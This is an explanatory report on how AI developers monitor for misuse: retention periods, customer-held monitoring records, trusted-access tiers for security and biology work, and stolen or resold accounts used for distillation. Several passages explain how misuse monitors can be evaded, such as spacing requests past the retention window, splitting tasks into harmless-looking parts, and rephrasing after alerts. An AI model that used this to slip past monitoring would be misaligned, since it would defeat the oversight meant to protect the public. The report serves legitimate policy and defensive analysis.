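The companies most affected by the rule had often chosen zero retention because of their own legal duties. US hospitals and other health organisations can share patient data with a supplier only under a contract called a business associate agreement. InfoQ quoted a Reddit user whose organisation used Bedrock because it had such an agreement with AWS. It had none with Anthropic, so it would need a second agreement if Anthropic was going to receive the prompts, and it wasn't clear that Anthropic offered one for Bedrock. A German commenter called the rule "a deal breaker" and expected many other European companies to agree.

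Banks had a similar difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that regulated firms understood the security argument but still couldn't use the models. To add Anthropic as another trusted holder of data, they would have had to notify their customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive material. Eight members of a risk group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi wanted to know who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what data automated review could access, and when a person could look at it.

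Many of these firms accepted that somebody should review suspicious activity, but objected to the reviewer being an Anthropic employee. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain people are allowed to read. An Anthropic reviewer, however trustworthy, might have no right to see these documents. The firms already employ staff with the right clearance and training.

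Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, made the broadest criticism of how the rule reached Bedrock. In Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, he argued that customers had paid for a neutral place between themselves and the model developers. Once Anthropic could receive the text, he wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, but with fewer features". Customers would have to amend their data-processing agreements, add Anthropic to their lists of subcontractors and reconsider the legal basis for each use of the models.

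Farris also pointed out that AWS told customers the data left AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic told them it stayed in their AWS environment. He noted that both could be right if Anthropic's reviewers read the text where it was stored, but a customer's lawyers still couldn't promise that Anthropic never saw it.

Farris's last concern was the US CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can demand data that American companies control, even if it is stored abroad. Anthropic was working with the US government on its most capable model, and he doubted that the company would resist pressure to hand over customers' data. AWS is also an American company, so European customers were already exposed to US law before their text moved to Anthropic. Storing the prompts made a bigger difference, because courts can only obtain prompts that have been kept.

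On 10 June, PYMNTS relayed reports that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention terms. Microsoft was selling Anthropic's models to its own customers at the time. The reported limit was a precaution and doesn't mean that Microsoft had found the terms unacceptable.

Anthropic addressed some of these concerns by promising not to train new models on the data and to use it only for safety. It also limits human review and lets eligible organisations add their own encryption keys and get logs showing who looked at their data. These measures reduce the risk of abuse but don't remove the legal difficulty for a hospital or bank that isn't allowed to share the data at all.

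AWS later decided to keep the text and do any human review itself, which met Farris's main objection better than any promise could. Bedrock customers still have to accept the storage.

### Why 30 days?

Anthropic has published its reasons for storing data but not for choosing this period. Help Net Security noted that the company said only that it had to keep data "for a meaningful period of time".

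How long a provider stores requests affects what a monitor can find. If the attacker in the worked example sends one request every two days, a 30-day store never holds more than about 15 of the 20 requests, so the probability peaks at 25% instead of 91%. With one request every three days, the store holds about ten and the probability stays near 1%. A 90-day store would hold all 20 in both cases, but it would keep three times as much text from honest users. A patient attacker can therefore avoid detection by spacing out requests, unless the provider keeps some kind of score after deleting the text.

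A shorter retention period might be enough for other attacks. An investigator doesn't need a month of records to notice that someone sent 300 versions of one prompt in an afternoon, and the investigation of the espionage campaign took ten days. The choice of 30 days may partly follow convention, since OpenAI already kept its standard abuse logs for that long. Anthropic could help show whether 30 days is needed by publishing the age of the oldest useful record in its past investigations.

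Anthropic can keep flagged conversations beyond this period, for up to two years. That helps with long investigations, but only if something in the conversation triggered a flag.

### Keeping everything, flagged requests or one customer's records

Keeping only flagged requests, as AWS does for OpenAI's models on Bedrock, intrudes much less on honest users and works against someone who sends a few openly dangerous requests. But it could fail completely against someone who carefully splits a task into separate requests. In the worked example, each request alone has a 0.002% probability of being part of an attack, so a sensible classifier would flag none of them. AWS would then store none of them, and investigators would have no requests to examine even if they later learned the attacker's name.

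A lower threshold would preserve more evidence of misuse. But if a classifier flags every request that is only twice as likely to come from an attacker, the provider stores much of its ordinary traffic, and the privacy advantage shrinks.

OpenAI's Safety Retention clause is narrower still, because OpenAI withdraws ZDR only from a particular customer, after written notice. Another customer's behaviour doesn't force a hospital that has given no cause for concern to store its patients' data with OpenAI. For most organisations with legal duties of confidentiality, this is the easiest of the three approaches to accept.

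Withdrawing zero data retention (ZDR) has two weaknesses as a way to find misuse. First, OpenAI can't recover text it has already deleted, so it needs a reason for suspicion that remains after the text is gone, such as a count of flags. Second, it stores only later requests. If it withdrew ZDR after the tenth of the 20 requests, it would have only the last ten, which alone give a 1% probability of misuse. It would reach 91% only if it had also kept a score for the first ten.

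The other weakness is that OpenAI notifies the customer before it starts keeping the customer's text. The notice lets an honest customer look for a stolen key or a bad user, but it also gives a dishonest one time to stop or move to another account before the first record exists.

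## Letting the customer hold the monitoring records

Retention involves four separate powers: storing the records, holding the encryption keys, running the software that searches the records for misuse, and reading what the software flags. The dispute over the 30-day rule treated these as a single question. When Anthropic introduced the rule in June 2026, it had all four powers on its own API, unless an eligible customer had arranged to use its own keys. Many regulated firms could accept software searching their text, but not an outside company storing it or an outsider reading it.

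Since August, Anthropic has announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing, each of which divides these powers differently. Google already does something similar for one Gemini model.

| Arrangement | Stores the records | Holds the keys | Runs the detection software | May read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June rule on Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the customer by arrangement | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
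| EFS on Anthropic's API | Customer | Customer | Anthropic | Customer's staff |
| EFS on Bedrock or Google-managed Claude | Customer | Customer | AWS or Google | Customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | Customer | Not specified | OpenAI | Customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | OpenAI | Customer | OpenAI | Customer's staff |
| Google Frontier Models | Google, inside the customer's environment | Google | Google | Google staff under the online terms, nobody at Google by default under a Master Agreement |

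The developer or the cloud company runs the detection software in every case, because a dishonest customer could turn off software it ran itself.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

An organisation has to apply, and Anthropic warns on its application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that completing the form does not guarantee access. An accepted customer, say a bank, sets up storage in its own cloud account and chooses the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.

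When one of the bank's analysts sends a request to Fable, the real-time classifiers check it as usual. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Anthropic's systems then move the prompt and the answer to the bank's storage and promptly delete the temporary copies. The records have to stay there for 30 days, so the retention period hasn't changed.

The bank owns these records, but its own team can't read them directly, according to *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Citing Anthropic's documentation, the article reports that the records are in a protected format and may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers. It gives no reason for the restriction, but Anthropic may want to hide the reasoning from competitors or stop customers from altering the records.

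The detection software then searches the stored text. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg that it would run occasional 15-minute scans (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). It is unclear whether each scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. Anthropic's September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, describes the software as analysing a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials.

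If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a file that the bank's security team can collect from its cloud storage or through an API. The file contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. The team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform, it should respond within seven days. Since the team can't read the stored records directly, it may have to find the same conversations in the bank's own logs. In that case, a customer that keeps no logs would have little to investigate.

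In September, Anthropic said these warnings went directly to the customer and did not mention receiving a copy. By November, Turow was saying that Anthropic would also get an alert, but not access to the underlying data. That alert matters a great deal if the customer is the one doing wrong.

It is less clear who gets the second alert on a cloud platform. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that AWS and Google operate the safeguards for Bedrock and for Google-managed Claude, and that all the data stays in their environments. This might mean that AWS or Google gets the alert instead of Anthropic, or only that the text stays in the cloud provider's environment.

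### A gap between September and the new year

Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September 2026, after Bloomberg reported in August that the company was working on it. More than 100 customers had helped design it. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* connects the change to competition from OpenAI, which had reaffirmed ZDR for its most capable models in August.

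On 23 November Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had already tried the system privately. The beta covers Bedrock, Google Cloud, Anthropic's own platform and the version of that platform sold through AWS. Anthropic had also promised support for Microsoft Foundry and for Claude Enterprise, its product for companies' own staff. Foundry support is due later, and the November reports don't list Claude Enterprise.

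On Anthropic's platform, EFS covers only requests sent through the main text interface, the Messages API. It excludes uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, the containers in which Claude runs code, and the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. It also excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The beta therefore doesn't yet solve the problem for many hospitals, which had some of the strongest legal reasons to object to the June rule.

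In the meantime, eligible companies could use the interim ZDR arrangement for Fable. The arrangement is normally limited to internal applications, but certain products built on Claude may extend it to their own eligible business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

For almost 12 weeks between the announcement and the beta, a group of large companies could use Fable without anyone storing the text, even though Anthropic had called storage essential for catching sophisticated attacks weeks earlier. This doesn't prove that Anthropic had exaggerated, because it knew who these customers were and could reasonably expect few of them to be attackers. But knowing that a customer was a well-known bank wouldn't have helped it detect that the bank's key had been stolen, and stolen keys were one of its main reasons for keeping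 records.

On Bedrock this gap ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all Fable traffic from eligible customers for up to 30 days. A firm that hasn't set up its own storage by then may have to let AWS hold its text or stop using Fable.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system on 19 August, while testing it with early customers. The system is for businesses and API customers, and doesn't change the settings for people who use ChatGPT on a personal plan.

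Private Safety Processing supplements the existing checks on single requests with automated systems that look at related interactions together. The text of these interactions can stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and can choose to share the relevant text to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

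Suppose a law firm is defending someone accused of writing malware, and its lawyers spend a week asking a model how the program works. OpenAI might receive a signal such as "cyber, high severity" with nothing to show that the work was legal research. If OpenAI then restricted the firm's access, the firm would have to decide whether to disclose privileged material to restore it. Human reviewers at OpenAI could have corrected the mistake only if they had been allowed to read the text.

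OpenAI promised a technical white paper and the start of a wider rollout in September. By early December it appeared to have published neither the paper nor a notice that the rollout had begun. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* had pointed out in August that the technical detail wasn't public. Anthropic announced its system later but has a public beta and documentation that customers can check.

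### What the software can see

Both companies promise that their staff can't read the customer's text, but software has to decrypt the text to search it, wherever it is stored. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this its main criticism, and adds that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. A customer that holds the encryption keys can cut off access later, but while the software is running, the customer has to trust it to send out only what the developer has described.

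Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible because security products have worked with derived signals for a generation. He thinks verification is the hard part. He also warns that the system does not provide a forensic record, so customers have to keep evidence themselves.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Sai Deep Tetali for the computing association USENIX, discusses two technical ways to reduce the need for trust. Confidential computing uses hardware that hides data from whoever operates the machine, even while a program is working on it. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. With both, a bank could confirm that only the approved detection software was reading its records. Tetali, who leads the team that builds private infrastructure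 at OpenAI, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because each new version of the detector is a different program that someone has to inspect and approve.

OpenAI is also running early tests of private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. Any misuse checks would then have to run inside the same protected environment as the model.

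Customer storage also changes whom a court would ask for the data. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs. Under EFS, the logs exist but are stored in the customer's account. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, neither company had addressed whether someone suing the developer could obtain them.

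Storing the records in the customer's environment can mean little by itself. Under Google's arrangement for its Frontier Models, the logs are kept there, but Google holds the keys and runs the searches. Google Cloud also doesn't describe any alert to the customer's security team, so if a customer's Master Agreement rules out human review, a flag might never reach a human. This matters less than it would for Fable, because Google's arrangement covers only one model.

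### A stolen key or a dishonest employee

EFS works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's API key to look for weaknesses in the bank's own network, the bank's security team learns of it from the Safety Case, and Anthropic gets its own alert. The team can read the bank's logs, see that none of the bank's programs sent those requests, and cancel the key. Anthropic can suspend the account but can't read the text, so it would struggle to tell the thief's requests from the bank's. The roles are much the same under Private Safety Processing, where OpenAI sees the category and severity.

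This is arguably better than having the developer's staff review the text. A reviewer at Anthropic wouldn't know that the bank has no office in the country the requests came from, or that the supposed tester left the company in March.

Speed is more of a problem, because the scans are periodic and search text the model has already answered. The thief may have what they wanted before anyone gets an alert. A customer that takes the full seven days to respond gives the thief another week, unless Anthropic steps in first. Customers can limit the damage by replacing keys often. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for approved security professionals requires members who use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, but most customers aren't members.

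A thief who has taken over the bank's whole cloud account, not just its API key, might also be able to delete the Safety Cases or the records. EFS lets the bank send each alert straight to a separate security system, which makes it harder to hide what happened.

The customer also has good reason to investigate a dishonest employee. If an engineer at a bank uses Fable to write a program for breaking into a competitor, the bank's security team gets the Safety Case and can match the flagged requests to a person and remove that person's access. Anthropic learns the category of harm but probably not the employee's name. By itself, it can only cut off some or all of the bank's access, which would also affect honest colleagues. Banks already monitor staff for insider threats and have people cleared to read confidential material.

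This fails if the engineer manages the storage or works on the team that receives the alerts. A bank can avoid that by sending Safety Cases to people who don't administer the AI system, such as its internal auditors. At a small company, one person may do both jobs.

The monitoring also covers AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. The only person in the company who might have a motive to hide that is whoever set the agent up badly.

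### When the customer is the attacker

The main objection to both systems is that the alert may go to the wrongdoer. If an approved company is preparing an attack, its staff receive the Safety Case, and only they can read the evidence. They also write the report back to Anthropic, so they can call the alert a false alarm. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could have opened the flagged conversations without the company's help.

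The alert might even help the attackers. It shows them which transcripts were flagged and under what category, so they could rephrase the next task and see whether it avoids being flagged. They would risk sending Anthropic several alerts, but a patient group might accept a few.

Anthropic has three possible replies. The first is that it decides who is eligible. This probably excludes most criminals, who tend to use stolen accounts or newly created companies and would have trouble passing as a regulated bank. But the terms depend on Anthropic's agreement with each organisation, so outsiders can't judge how strict the checks are. Checking a company's identity also reveals little about what its managers may later order staff to do.

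The alert that Anthropic receives is a stronger protection, because the customer doesn't control it. If a company keeps triggering alerts for offensive cyber work and dismissing them all, Anthropic can see the pattern without reading any of the company's traffic. It could then demand an explanation, suspend the account or presumably end the company's use of EFS and store its later traffic itself. OpenAI's severity rating is useful here because it can distinguish one serious warning from many trivial ones.

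But a developer that acts on alerts alone can't check them. An honest security company might trigger the same pattern as an attacker, and both would say their work was legitimate. If the developer suspends everyone with many alerts, it punishes some of its best customers, and if it accepts every explanation, the attackers can continue. It could require suspicious customers to show their text to an independent reviewer, but neither company has described such an arrangement.

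Real-time blocking works whoever the customer is, and neither system removes it. It is strongest against openly dangerous requests and weakest against tasks split into harmless-looking parts, and catching those tasks was the original reason for storing records.

These replies seem adequate for Anthropic's intended customers, who are mostly large, identifiable and more likely to be victims of theft than attackers. The replies would be much less convincing if any company could sign up for EFS with a credit card. The eligibility rules are therefore part of the safeguard, and a competitor that copied the storage design without them would have a much weaker system.

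### Products with outside users

A software company that builds a product on Claude is in a different position, because the person misusing the model is the company's own customer. Suppose an accounting tool has 10,000 business users, and one of them splits a phishing campaign across dozens of harmless-looking requests. The tool's maker would receive the Safety Case and could block that user without affecting the others. Anthropic would know that something had happened in the product, but might be able to stop it only by suspending the maker.

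The maker isn't the wrongdoer here, so it can be expected to act on the alert, though it may hesitate if the user is its biggest client. It may also have no right to read the evidence if it has promised its business clients that their text stays private. It would then have to pass the alert to the client's security team, which again risks alerting the attacker, since the client may be the one responsible.

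Anthropic has been more careful with outside users than with a company's own staff. It limited the interim ZDR arrangement to internal applications, with exceptions for certain products. In its Cyber Verification Program, approved members with a retention exemption can use ZDR for internal work, but a defensive security product sold to others must have data retention switched on. In September, Anthropic said it was still working on support for other companies' products that serve customers eligible for EFS.

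### Detection results are still missing

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many attacks its system catches, how many honest customers it flags, or how long an attack runs before the first alert. Anthropic calls its safeguards "state-of-the-art" in the September announcement but gives no figures. Its work with more than 100 customers shows that the design suits large buyers, but not whether it detects misuse.

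Anthropic illustrates the need for EFS with an operation from its September threat report. Someone targeted about 50 organisations, using an AI agent that delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation is a good example of misuse spread over many requests. But all the operations in that report used models below Fable and Mythos, so this one isn't evidence of how EFS performs.

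The research monitors described in the previous section caught about two thirds to three quarters of staged attacks. EFS may do better or worse, depending partly on the length of its rolling window. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic hadn't said how long that was. In the earlier example of an attacker who sends one request every two days, 30 days of records could raise the probability of misuse to 25%. If the software analyzed only a week of records, about a quarter of what the customer stored, they would include about four requests and the probability would be 0.016%.

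Separate storage may also make it harder to connect attacks on different customers. If a group steals API keys from five companies and gives each account a fifth of the task, the evidence is split among five storage areas, each with its own encryption keys. Anthropic says that effective detection has to link activity across accounts, but hasn't explained whether EFS can link accounts that belong to different customers or only those of a single customer. Anthropic could compare the alerts if each part of the task was suspicious enough to trigger one.

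Customers also need to know how many false alarms to expect, because their own staff now have to review them. At the 1.47% false alarm rate of the research monitor that grouped related conversations, a company with 50,000 conversations a day would have to review 735 of them, each within seven days. Anthropic has presumably set its threshold much higher to avoid this, but a higher threshold means missing more attacks.

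## Approved exceptions for security and biology work

Some legitimate work involves the same steps as an attack. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic used both examples in August 2026 to explain why beneficial and harmful biology requests are hard to tell apart. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) describes the same difficulty in cybersecurity. Companies pay penetration testers to try to break into their systems, and a tester may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

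A single set of restrictions therefore either blocks specialists or helps some attackers. The developers address this through trusted access, vetting a person or organisation and then letting them use a model with fewer restrictions in one field. The developer has to know who the user is, which is easier when it runs the login itself than when a cloud company does.

### Mythos for approved users

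Mythos has the same weights as Fable but looser safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing, a group of vetted partners that defend critical software. By September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, customers could get the next version through trusted access programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The Cyber Verification Program previously had one level of access, which covered Opus and Sonnet models. In early October, Anthropic introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

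| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
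| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The tier determines how far Anthropic loosens the cybersecurity safeguards, so even a Mythos user may be refused help with an exploit. At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, and keeps the biology safeguards on.

Access has widened a great deal since June. The first version of Mythos went only to Glasswing's partners, but an independent researcher with a government ID and a paid personal plan can now apply to use the latest version.

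### Daybreak approval covers one setup

OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. With Blue, some general models refuse defensive work less often. Red adds specialised models for penetration testing and exploit development. When OpenAI launched the tiers in August, SiliconANGLE reported that Blue did not support checking whether a newly discovered vulnerability could be exploited.

According to OpenAI, approval for Blue applies only to the person or service, workspace or API organisation and project, model, and product surface it was granted for. An engineer can therefore get help with a question in one project but not in another. Red needs separate approval.

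The effect of approval also depends on the model and the API. In late 2026, OpenAI gave Blue customers reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but kept the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol. Even a Red customer needs further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a Red customer gets reduced refusals through OpenAI's newer Responses API but not through the older Chat Completions API.

Approval also has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on. On the API, an organisation's owner has to enable it for a specific project other than the default one. In the Codex app, users turn it on before making a request. This is inconvenient, but if someone forgets the setting, the result is usually an unnecessary refusal rather than looser safeguards in a public product.

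Daybreak doesn't include ZDR, which customers must arrange separately. If a project already has ZDR, OpenAI requires customers to set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. This suggests that some customers can already use that monitoring system.

### A security firm moves to a cloud platform

Suppose a penetration testing firm has Red Team Access on Anthropic's direct API and Anthropic's approval to test clients' systems as a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished reports. The firm wants to move this work to a cloud platform.

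Anthropic lets the firm link a new cloud account to the same Anthropic organisation without applying again or proving its identity and qualifications a second time, but the link alone isn't enough.

On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the firm runs a command to prove that it controls the project and then turns on its tier. It also has to accept Google's safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. If it adds a second project, it has to repeat all these steps.

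The move can also change who holds the records. When a project sets `advanced_ai_enabled` to true for the Cyber Verification Program, Google Cloud puts even an Opus model in its strictest logging tier and keeps all prompts and answers. Those prompts may describe unfixed flaws in the systems of the firm's clients, so the firm should check its client contracts before agreeing to the logging and sharing.

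Amazon Bedrock might not accept the firm's approval. An earlier version of Anthropic's page on the program ruled out both Bedrock and Google's platform. In October, Anthropic still limited access on Bedrock because the service didn't support human review of automated safety flags, which the program requires by default. Only customers exempt from data retention could use the program there, so the Bedrock customers with the loosest blocking were also those whose text nobody stored. Anthropic presumably trusted these customers enough to allow both.

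Since then, AWS has described human review of flagged Fable traffic, and EFS has opened in beta on Bedrock. If Anthropic accepts the firm into EFS, the firm may be able to use its tier on Bedrock, but it should confirm this before moving. Claude Platform on AWS would be simpler, because the firm would only have to link its account and turn on its tier.

It is less clear whether the approval for client work carries over. Anthropic approves each service separately, based on how it runs and who operates the model, and doesn't let applicants edit a submitted form. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the program, so the firm would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

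The firm would have to apply again to get the same access in Anthropic's own chat app, because Anthropic treats Claude accounts and API accounts as separate organisations and approval for one doesn't cover the other.

If the firm also used OpenAI's models on Bedrock, it would have to change its software because OpenAI uses separate model names for Blue and Red there. Both names refer to GPT-5.6 models, so the firm may not be able to use GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock. Ordinary Daybreak approval also excludes customer-facing work, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner program that lets approved companies use the models in products, managed services and client projects.

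### The separate program for biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards. In early September, IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only. Approval for cybersecurity work does not loosen the biology safeguards.

Anthropic's short description of the program lists the models but not the channels, so a laboratory that uses Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud can't assume that approval will apply there. If the program requires human review of flags, as the cybersecurity program does, the same difficulty could arise on Bedrock.

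For researchers without approval, Fable may also answer some questions while a weaker model answers others. IntuitionLabs advises them to record the exact model and any fallbacks, and to repeat important analyses. A difference between two results might come from the model rather than the biology.

Vetting is harder in biology because the most dangerous applicants may have excellent qualifications. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons and materially improve their chances. A state weapons programme could employ published scientists, so checking credentials would do little to exclude it. Anthropic planned to approve particular beneficial uses as well as people. This makes more sense than approving people alone, but Anthropic then has to detect when the work departs from the approved use.

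Anthropic also has its own interest in who gets access. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from both Mythos and Opus models while the company still blocked life science research in its most capable model. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reported in September that the company had built a laboratory and intended to run drug programmes. Anthropic said these would cover areas that traditional companies found financially unattractive, which should limit direct competition. A laboratory that was denied access might still reasonably want someone outside Anthropic to review the decision.

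### More freedom in exchange for more monitoring

Members accept closer supervision in return for fewer refusals. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires data storage even for Opus models, which other customers can use with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form, excluded organisations with ZDR, but the company later relaxed this rule.

Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Individuals who want Daybreak need a physical security key, and OpenAI turns off password sign-in on their accounts. If they lose every sign-in method and recovery key, they may lose the account permanently.

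*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a critical post about these restrictions, compares them with banks' customer checks. Banks learn what is normal for a customer and examine riskier customers more closely. The post questions whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to protect itself from liability. Both motives would lead to much the same checks, so we can't tell from the checks which one Anthropic has.

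An approved exception relies less on classifiers, which can stop a dangerous answer before the user sees it, and more on records and verified names, which mainly help investigators afterwards. That risk seems reasonable for a penetration testing firm that has a reputation to lose and works on systems whose owners can repair them. It is harder to justify for the most dangerous biology, where the harm may be impossible to reverse.

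### Who waits, and who is left out

The rules favour established organisations. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red.

Access can also depend on where customers are and whom they serve. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers whether someone could compel a customer to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also reviews every new Specialized Access application with the US government, so a European team that tests power grids may depend on a foreign government's involvement. Anthropic says that most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access, and that it is working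 with the US government to approve more organisations abroad.

The other complaint is delay. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". His company had already gained access through Anthropic's program and was promoting what it could do, but his point is serious for a team responding to a break-in, when even the two-day target for Defense Access may be too slow.

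Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. It also gives qualifying applicants access to a lower tier while it considers them for a higher one. A security team would still be safer applying before an emergency.

Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee they would regain access.

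The greatest danger is that a thief takes over an approved account and gains its looser safeguards. Anthropic limits this risk by replacing API keys weekly, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from Defense Access members. It recommends that customers use software that proves its identity and receives temporary credentials instead. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses, so a copied key alone shouldn't work from the thief's computer.

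These controls protect well against leaked keys. They help much less if an attacker controls an approved employee's laptop or if the employee is the attacker, and in those cases the developer depends on monitoring.

### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the pause would last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard. The article gives no measure of that standard, so customers can't estimate when the pause will end.

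Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes this from a delay in training the next model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

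The release pause departs from Anthropic's approach to Fable 5, which it launched with very broad classifiers to avoid a delay of weeks or months. The pause may spare honest users another launch with many false alarms, but they get no new model in the meantime.

The pause applies to general release, and it is unclear whether approved users could receive a new Mythos model first. If they did, the gap between their access and everyone else's would grow, and applicants would lose more from a slow review or a missing cloud channel. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before the announcement, so the pause on new models doesn't end existing customers' access to it.

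## Stolen and resold access across channels

A ban ends one account's access at one company. Someone who holds 20 other accounts, or buys access from a reseller with thousands of them, can continue within minutes, perhaps through a different channel.

People get stolen or resold access in four main ways. They open fraudulent accounts with a false identity or another person's card. They buy resold access, often a share of a stranger's genuine account, such as a monthly subscription. They steal API keys from customers, who are then billed for the thief's use. They also steal cloud credentials, such as an administrator's login. A thief can do more damage with these than with an API key, and may be able to create new keys, switch on models the customer never used and read the customer's files.

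| Kind of access | Who is likely to see the first signs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent account | The company that runs sign-up and billing, which is the cloud company on a cloud platform | The same company |
| Resold account | The company that runs the login, if it notices one account serving many people | The same company, since the holder profits from the resale |
| Stolen API key | The customer, from its bill and logs, or whoever monitors the requests | The customer or the company that issued the key |
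| Stolen cloud credentials | The customer and the cloud company | The customer and the cloud company |

A model's developer may not see misuse that happens through stolen cloud access. If a thief uses a stolen AWS login to reach Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic receives neither the login records nor the prompts and responses. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic can read flagged requests to Claude, but Microsoft handles the logins, so Anthropic might spot an attack without knowing that the attacker was using a customer's stolen access.

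### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

The largest cases developers have disclosed involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when competitors secretly distil Claude, partly because the copy may gain dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

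Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which forward customers' requests through their own accounts. Anthropic says these services spread their traffic across its API and third-party clouds, and replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic didn't say how many of those accounts were on a cloud platform.

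Anthropic compared IP addresses, technical details of the requests and servers to work out who was behind the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same groups on their own platforms.

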